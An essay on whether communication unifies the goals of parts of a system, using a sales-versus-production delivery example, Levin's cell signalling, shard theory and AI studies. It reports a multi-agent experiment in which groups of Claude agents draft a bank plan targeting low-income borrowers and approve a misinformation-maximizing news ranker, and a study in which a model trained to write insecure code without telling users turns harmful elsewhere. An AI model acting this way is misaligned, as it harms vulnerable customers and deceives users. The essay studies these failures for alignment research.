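Parts can be integrated without sharing a single goal, as in the example of sales and production departments that have to agree on a delivery date. Putting numbers on their dispute helps test whether integration leads to a shared goal.

### Day 10, day 30 and day 20

Suppose sales wants an order to go out on day 10 and production wants day 30. Each department's loss is the squared distance between the actual day, t, and the day it wants:

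sales' loss = (t − 10)²

production's loss = (t − 30)²

If the departments tell each other everything, sales learns that production's loss would be 400 on day 10, and production learns that sales' loss would be 400 on day 30. But this information doesn't change either department's loss formula, so sales' loss is still lowest on day 10 and production's on day 30. Every day in between is a possible compromise. Moving from one of these days to another always helps one department at the other's expense, so complete information doesn't determine which day they should choose.

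A joint objective does. If both departments have to minimize the sum of their losses, they face

(t − 10)² + (t − 30)² = 2(t − 20)² + 200

and choose day 20. This assumes that both losses count equally. If sales' loss has weight w and production's has weight 1 − w, the best day is 30 − 20w, which is day 15 when w is 0.75. Somebody has to set that weight, and the departments could know every fact about the order without knowing what it should be.

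In a different company, both departments want the lowest total loss from the start, but only sales knows about day 10 and only production knows about day 30. Each guesses 20 for the number it lacks, so sales proposes day 15 and production proposes day 25. Once they exchange numbers, both propose day 20. These departments are a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, and they needed only a channel that could carry two numbers, even very slowly.

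The order goes out on day 20 in both companies, so the date alone doesn't show whether the departments share a goal. Letting production set the date by itself would show this. In the second company, production would keep day 20, but a production department that had only accepted a compromise would move the order to day 30.

### Deals, markets and mergers

Communication can still make divided parts behave much more like one agent, because it lets them find trades. Suppose sales wants two orders shipped on day 10, and production wants both shipped on day 30. Sales cares four times as much about the first order as the second, and production the reverse. Each department's loss on an order is the square of the number of days from its preferred date, multiplied by four for the order it cares about more. If they ship both orders on day 20, each department loses 4 × 100 + 100 = 500. If they ship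 the first on day 14 and the second on day 26, each loses only 4 × 16 + 256 = 320. A single planner minimizing the total loss would choose the same two days.

The departments can't find this deal unless they know how much each order matters to the other. They also have to believe each other, since either department could exaggerate, as in the cheap-talk model. Even if they reach the deal, it lasts only as long as both need it.

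Merging goals would go further. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) mentions that advanced AIs might be able to coordinate by doing something like merging their utility functions. For the two departments, this would mean permanently adopting one weighted sum of their losses. They would then have a single goal, but this requires a way to bind both departments to the agreement as well as a way to communicate.

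In an online discussion about whether the subagents inside a powerful AI would merge, one participant suggested that enough training might make them cohere, or that the subagent with the most stable goals might win. Another thought that training could remove outright contradictions between their models or goals but would leave separate subagents in place. Subsystems for nanotechnology and for social reasoning work better as specialists, and no mind can retrieve everything it remembers and process it in one place.

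A third participant proposed internal prediction markets to get around limited bandwidth. Subagents would bet on what the system will observe next or which action is good, and the price would combine what they all know into one number. A subagent that noticed an inconsistency could profit by correcting it. This could work well for predictions, because the system can observe the outcome and pay the winners. But a bet on which action is good needs a standard for deciding who won. Sales and production would disagree about which delivery date was best, so they would need a joint objective to settle the bet and could not get it from the market.

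The participants also asked what counts as a subagent. A person who uses the protein-folding program AlphaFold is still one agent with a tool, and a mind could likewise have one part that holds the goals and many specialized parts that serve it. Functional modules alone therefore don't show that a mind has divided goals, and it could have a single goal without merging them.

### Cells that cannot tell whose signal it is

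The biologist Michael Levin describes a case in which communication may change what the parts pursue. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) defines an individual by the scale of the goals it can pursue. A goal here is a state that a system works to reach or restore despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature. A single cell keeps its own condition within livable limits, but cells together can pursue goals that make no sense for one cell. For example, an axolotl, a kind of salamander, can regrow a lost limb wherever it was cut, and growth stops when the limb is complete.

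Levin's proposed explanation relies on electrical signaling between cells, and especially on gap junctions, which connect the insides of neighboring cells. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* contrasts them with ordinary signaling, in which one cell releases a chemical and another detects it with a receptor. A molecule that passes through a gap junction goes straight into the next cell. If an injury causes a burst of calcium that spreads to a neighboring cell, that cell has no way to distinguish it from calcium caused by its own injury. *Bioelectric networks* calls this an "owner wiping property". Each cell still responds to the stress inside it, but that now includes its neighbors' stress. According to this argument, the cells are as selfish as before, but the self now includes their neighbors.

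The delivery example shows why this could work where full information failed. Suppose each department reads its loss from a meter that shows only the sum of both departments' losses. Each can lower its reading only by lowering the sum, so both choose day 20. A gap junction similarly passes on the loss itself, whereas sales could read in an email that day 10 would mean a loss of 400 for production without bearing any of that loss.

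The residual stream partly resembles stress signaling between cells, because a component reads a sum with no label for the layer that wrote each part. But cells already work to reduce stress before any signal arrives, and they can all respond to a neighbor's stress as they would to their own. An attention head has no such drive. If training had built two conflicting influences into a network, the same unlabeled signal could strengthen one and weaken the other.

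Levin gives an example of cells deciding as a group. Cells on the left and right sides of an early embryo activate different genes. When experimenters disrupt the process that distinguishes the sides, a side may become "left" or "right" at random, but all its cells still match. This shows that the cells coordinate, but not that communication reconciled conflicting goals, because nothing suggests that individual cells favored one side.

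Cells in a body not only communicate but also descend from one fertilized egg, and evolution selects them together. *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* simulates how larger goals could arise. Cells interact as an embryo develops, and evolution favors the cell behaviors that bring the whole embryo closer to a target pattern. Selection on the embryo therefore acts as a joint objective, much as a single loss does in training. The simulation can show that communicating cells come to serve a larger goal under such selection, but not that communication alone would be enough.

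*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* adds that the border of the self can shrink again when the process breaks down, and Levin discusses cancer as a possible example. Experiments that open or close gap junctions without changing a cell's genes are more informative on this question than the simulation, because they change communication between the cells but not the cells' shared ancestry.

### Shards that share a view of the world

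Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started, describes by contrast how parts of a system could have the same information and still favor different outcomes. In their example, a baby drinks juice, and the sweet taste triggers a reward that strengthens whatever led the baby to drink. Over time this builds a "juice shard", an influence that steers the baby toward juice in similar situations. Other rewards build shards for playing with toys or interacting with adults. The baby might then go back and forth between an interesting adult and a bottle, which looks irrational if one expects the baby to have a single goal.

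In shard theory, shards influence a planner and don't control actions directly. If remembering the taste of juice has often led to plans that got juice for the baby, training strengthens the tendency to bring up that memory at the right moment. Bidding is the theory's term for this. The theory doesn't specify how the planner works or how it combines the bids.

Most shards respond to things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, rather than to raw sensations. If all the shards use one model, a lack of communication can't explain their conflicts. The juice shard and the adult shard can both use the information that the bottle is on the table and an aunt is at the door, yet one favors reaching for the bottle and the other favors smiling at the aunt.

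People disagree about whether shards share a world model. One of the theory's developers guessed that even the most advanced shards have no private world model to consult. A critic answered that people remember sad events more easily when they are sad, so different emotional states may come with different views of the world. He also cited a hypothesis by the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy about how people choose between, say, an apple and a chocolate bar. They propose that memories relevant to the choice sit in separate brain networks, with only a few connections leading to the neurons that weigh the evidence, so the networks have to take turns. On this view, the memory that juice tastes sweet is a small world model and also a shard, or at least an important part of one.

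If shards have separate memories and take turns on a narrow connection, some of their apparent conflict may come only from delay. A person might choose the chocolate because the memory of last month's toothache arrived too late. A wider connection would fix that, but it wouldn't determine how much a toothache matters compared with the taste of chocolate. If the shards already share one model, a wider connection wouldn't help at all.

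In another thought experiment from the debates about shard theory, the division comes from training. A three-layer network is rewarded for manipulating people, solving math problems and helping people. Each layer handles one of these tasks, and the reward for that task changes only that layer. The layers would come to favor different things, even though they exchange messages every time the network runs. Real training spreads credit over many weights, so any such division would be much less clean. The example still shows that the values in each part depend on which rewards changed its weights, and not just on the information it receives from the other parts.

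Shard theory also describes how a mind could move closer to a single goal without any agreement between its shards. A "be healthy" shard might steer a person away from the candy store. The candy shard then never becomes active, so no reward strengthens it, while the health shard keeps getting stronger. A shard that could plan across many situations might gradually displace the others. Good communication could speed this up, because such a shard would need to predict which situations activate the others.

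This is hard to test because shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Shards may be loosely connected subnetworks that compete to determine behavior, or a network's circuits may be so intertwined that each reward slightly changes all of them. In the second case, asking how well shards communicate would have no clear meaning.

### Shared values before fast messages

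Dai argues in the other direction, from shared goals to easier coordination. He reasons that companies stop growing at some size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. He attributes almost all of this cost to differences in values. Managers have to monitor employees whose interests differ from the company's, people misrepresent what they know, and both sides miss trades that would have helped them. If every worker were an AI that aimed to do what the chief executive wanted, these costs would nearly disappear, and companies could grow much larger.

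The parts of such a company would communicate well because they already shared a goal, as the members of a team do in Marschak and Radner's sense. In the argument from communication, good communication is instead supposed to produce the shared goal.

A commenter objected that value differences were not the main problem in the large companies he had worked for. The company's plan was so large and complex that he couldn't easily understand it, and explaining it fully to everybody would have been expensive even if they had all wanted the same thing. Dai replied that a company with fully aligned staff could run its divisions almost like separate firms, with a chief executive who looks for the rare cases in which coordination is worthwhile. He took this model from the economist Robin Hanson but was somewhat uncertain about it, because Hanson had also said that people with identical values can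 coordinate badly. The commenter ended up more convinced that conflicting interests are the larger problem, though neither he nor Dai had measured this.

*What fully automated firms will look like* puts more weight on communication. It predicts that an AI firm will look from the outside like a unified intelligence, because ideas can spread through it instantly with their full context. But the firm's workers would include millions of AI copies, so their common origins, rather than perfect communication, could explain much of this unity. It is also uncertain whether copies of one model still pursue the same goal once they have different jobs.

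### Groups of AI agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this at Anthropic and two other institutions. They compared a single AI agent with a group of agents running the same model and working toward a common goal in different roles. Most experiments used Claude models, and the main results are for Claude Opus 4.1.

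Ten of the twelve tasks took place in a simulated consulting firm. The researchers based each on conduct that a US federal agency had penalized. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. According to its data, low-income and minority customers bring in the most revenue because they often extend their loans or pay late fees. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern exchange emails, and a communication director writes the final proposal.

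In the other two tasks, a manager and several programmers built software. One program had to recommend news articles that would get many views, but false articles tended to get more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times. An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how the model should behave. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of misinformation among the recommended articles. All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the group's average score minus the single agent's:

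| Setting | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the groups did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Shen and colleagues report in a summary of the study that the single agent on the bank task scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. It refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed programs to improve customers' finances. The group scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Its plan singled out low-income zip codes and included documents to defend the strategy to regulators.

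Single agents refused more often than groups, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the gap between their ethics scores in the consulting tasks. Human raters who didn't know the source of each proposal also scored the groups lower, giving them an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a sample of 74 proposals. The raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, and their scores agreed only moderately with the AI grader's.

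The transcripts suggest two causes. Dividing the work gave many agents a narrow task, such as a financial projection, which they completed without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and later left them out of the conversation. In the software teams, agents had to approve each other's work and often did so without looking for conflicts. One agent had written a balanced method for ranking the news, but approved a colleague's strategy that maximized misinformation.

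The dropped concerns are partly a failure of integration, since the warning existed but didn't shape the decision. A faster email system wouldn't have fixed this, because the agents had received the emails. A single agent balanced the client's request against ethical limits, while the group came closer to pursuing only the business goal. The group was no less unified in that respect, so parts can converge on one goal by neglecting another.

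The comparison also offers some support for the argument from communication. A single agent handles the whole problem in one network with a wide internal channel, whereas the agents in a group exchange text, which carries far less information. With the same weights, the single agent was more consistent with its training. The researchers also asked it to simulate a discussion between the same roles, which makes role-playing a less likely explanation for the difference. But the groups also differed in how they divided the work, how many times they revised it and who wrote the final version, so the channel may not explain the difference.

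Shen and colleagues came closer to testing communication by sampling 90 consulting organizations of 3 to 16 agents each. The organizations varied in structure, roles and who could email whom, but none of these features had a strong effect on the gap. Hierarchies and hub-and-spoke designs, in which messages pass through a central agent, scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The results are evidence more about who can communicate with whom than about how quickly information passes between them. Because several features changed at once, the experiment could also have missed small effects.

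Some of these organizations also mixed ordinary agents with agents instructed to ignore ethics, which gave the parts conflicting goals. The mixed groups could exchange emails freely, but only groups made up entirely of one type or the other reached the best available combinations of business and ethics scores. Communication evidently didn't lead the mixed groups to efficient deals like the one between sales and production.

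The choice of model mattered much more. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in consulting and sepsis treatment but stayed the same size in news recommendations. Groups of Sonnet 4 agents showed a large gap, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in groups. GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Training seems to influence the result more than the channel does, because the same kind of channel produced a large gap with one model and almost none with another.

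### Broad effects of narrow training

Training can also change behavior far outside the area it targets. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. A company that trained one department to skip required steps wouldn't expect its other departments to change right away.

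This suggests that whatever shapes a model's behavior on code also shapes its behavior elsewhere, which is evidence against a strict division into parts with separate values. But the change came from new weights, not from better communication between existing parts. The model also gave harmful answers only some of the time, so it didn't simply acquire one new goal.

### Are larger models more coherent?

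Larger models usually have wider residual streams, so if wider channels unified goals, one might expect larger models to be more coherent. Two studies seem to disagree about whether they are.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions. They then tried to explain the choices by giving every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

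probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula fit larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences like those in Grace's fruit example. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had one in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

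But a company that always minimized the combined losses of its sales and production departments would also rank every delivery date without a cycle, however much the departments disagreed. Shard theory predicts conflict mainly when different contexts activate different shards, and the context may barely change over a long series of similar two-option questions.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have more similar preferences, even across model families. These models don't share a residual stream. The researchers suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data. If so, shared training can produce similar preferences without any communication between the models.

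Hägele and colleagues found only the mixed effect of size described earlier, but one of their experiments helps separate inconsistent errors from divided goals. They trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to that point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent. There was only one objective, so a conflict between goals can't explain the result. The larger models seem to have learned the target faster than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably.

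The researchers also averaged the answers from several attempts by o4-mini on difficult science questions. Doubling the number of attempts halved the variance but left the bias unchanged. Averaging many attempts can therefore make a system more consistent without correcting an error that all the attempts share.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make unpredictable mistakes on a long task. Neither study isolates bandwidth, nor do the studies of AI organizations and narrow training. A larger model has a wider stream, but usually also more layers and weights.

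### An experiment that would isolate bandwidth

Researchers could model the delivery problem with two small networks, one for sales and one for production, and vary only the channel between them.

1. Connect the networks with a channel that carries k numbers in each direction. Try values of k from 1 to 1,000, and adjust the networks' other layers so that every pair has the same number of weights and does the same amount of computation.

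2. Give each order a random customer's day and a random factory's day. The sales network sees the first and the production network sees the second, except on a few orders where both networks see both. A coin toss decides which network sets the date.

3. Train some pairs on separate losses and others on the sum.

4. After training, show both networks both days and let each set the date alone for the same orders.

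The result would be a score:

unification = 1 − (average gap between the two networks' dates) / (average gap between the customer's and the factory's days)

The score is 0 if one network chooses day 10 and the other day 30, and 1 if both choose day 20. To measure integration separately, the researchers could change the customer's day while the production network is setting the date, without showing the network the new day, and check whether the date it chooses also changes.

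If communication unifies goals, the unification score should rise with k even when the losses are separate. If the calculation at the start of this section is right, the score should stay near 0 at every width with separate losses. With a joint loss, it should be near 1 as soon as the channel can carry one accurate number each way.

The researchers would have to control for a side effect of ordinary training. When the sales network makes an error, the training program traces it back through the channel and also adjusts the production network's weights. This trains the production network toward the sales network's objective, and a wider channel could strengthen the effect. The researchers should therefore train each pair once with these corrections crossing the channel and once with them blocked. If the score rose only when the corrections could cross, the cause would be shared training rather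 than shared information.

A version with language models could give two copies of the same model opposing roles and limit their messages to 10, 1,000 or 100,000 tokens, while holding total computation constant. Each copy would then decide alone on a new order, with full information and nothing to gain from keeping the other copy's agreement. The copies might return to days 10 and 30 even after a long, friendly exchange.
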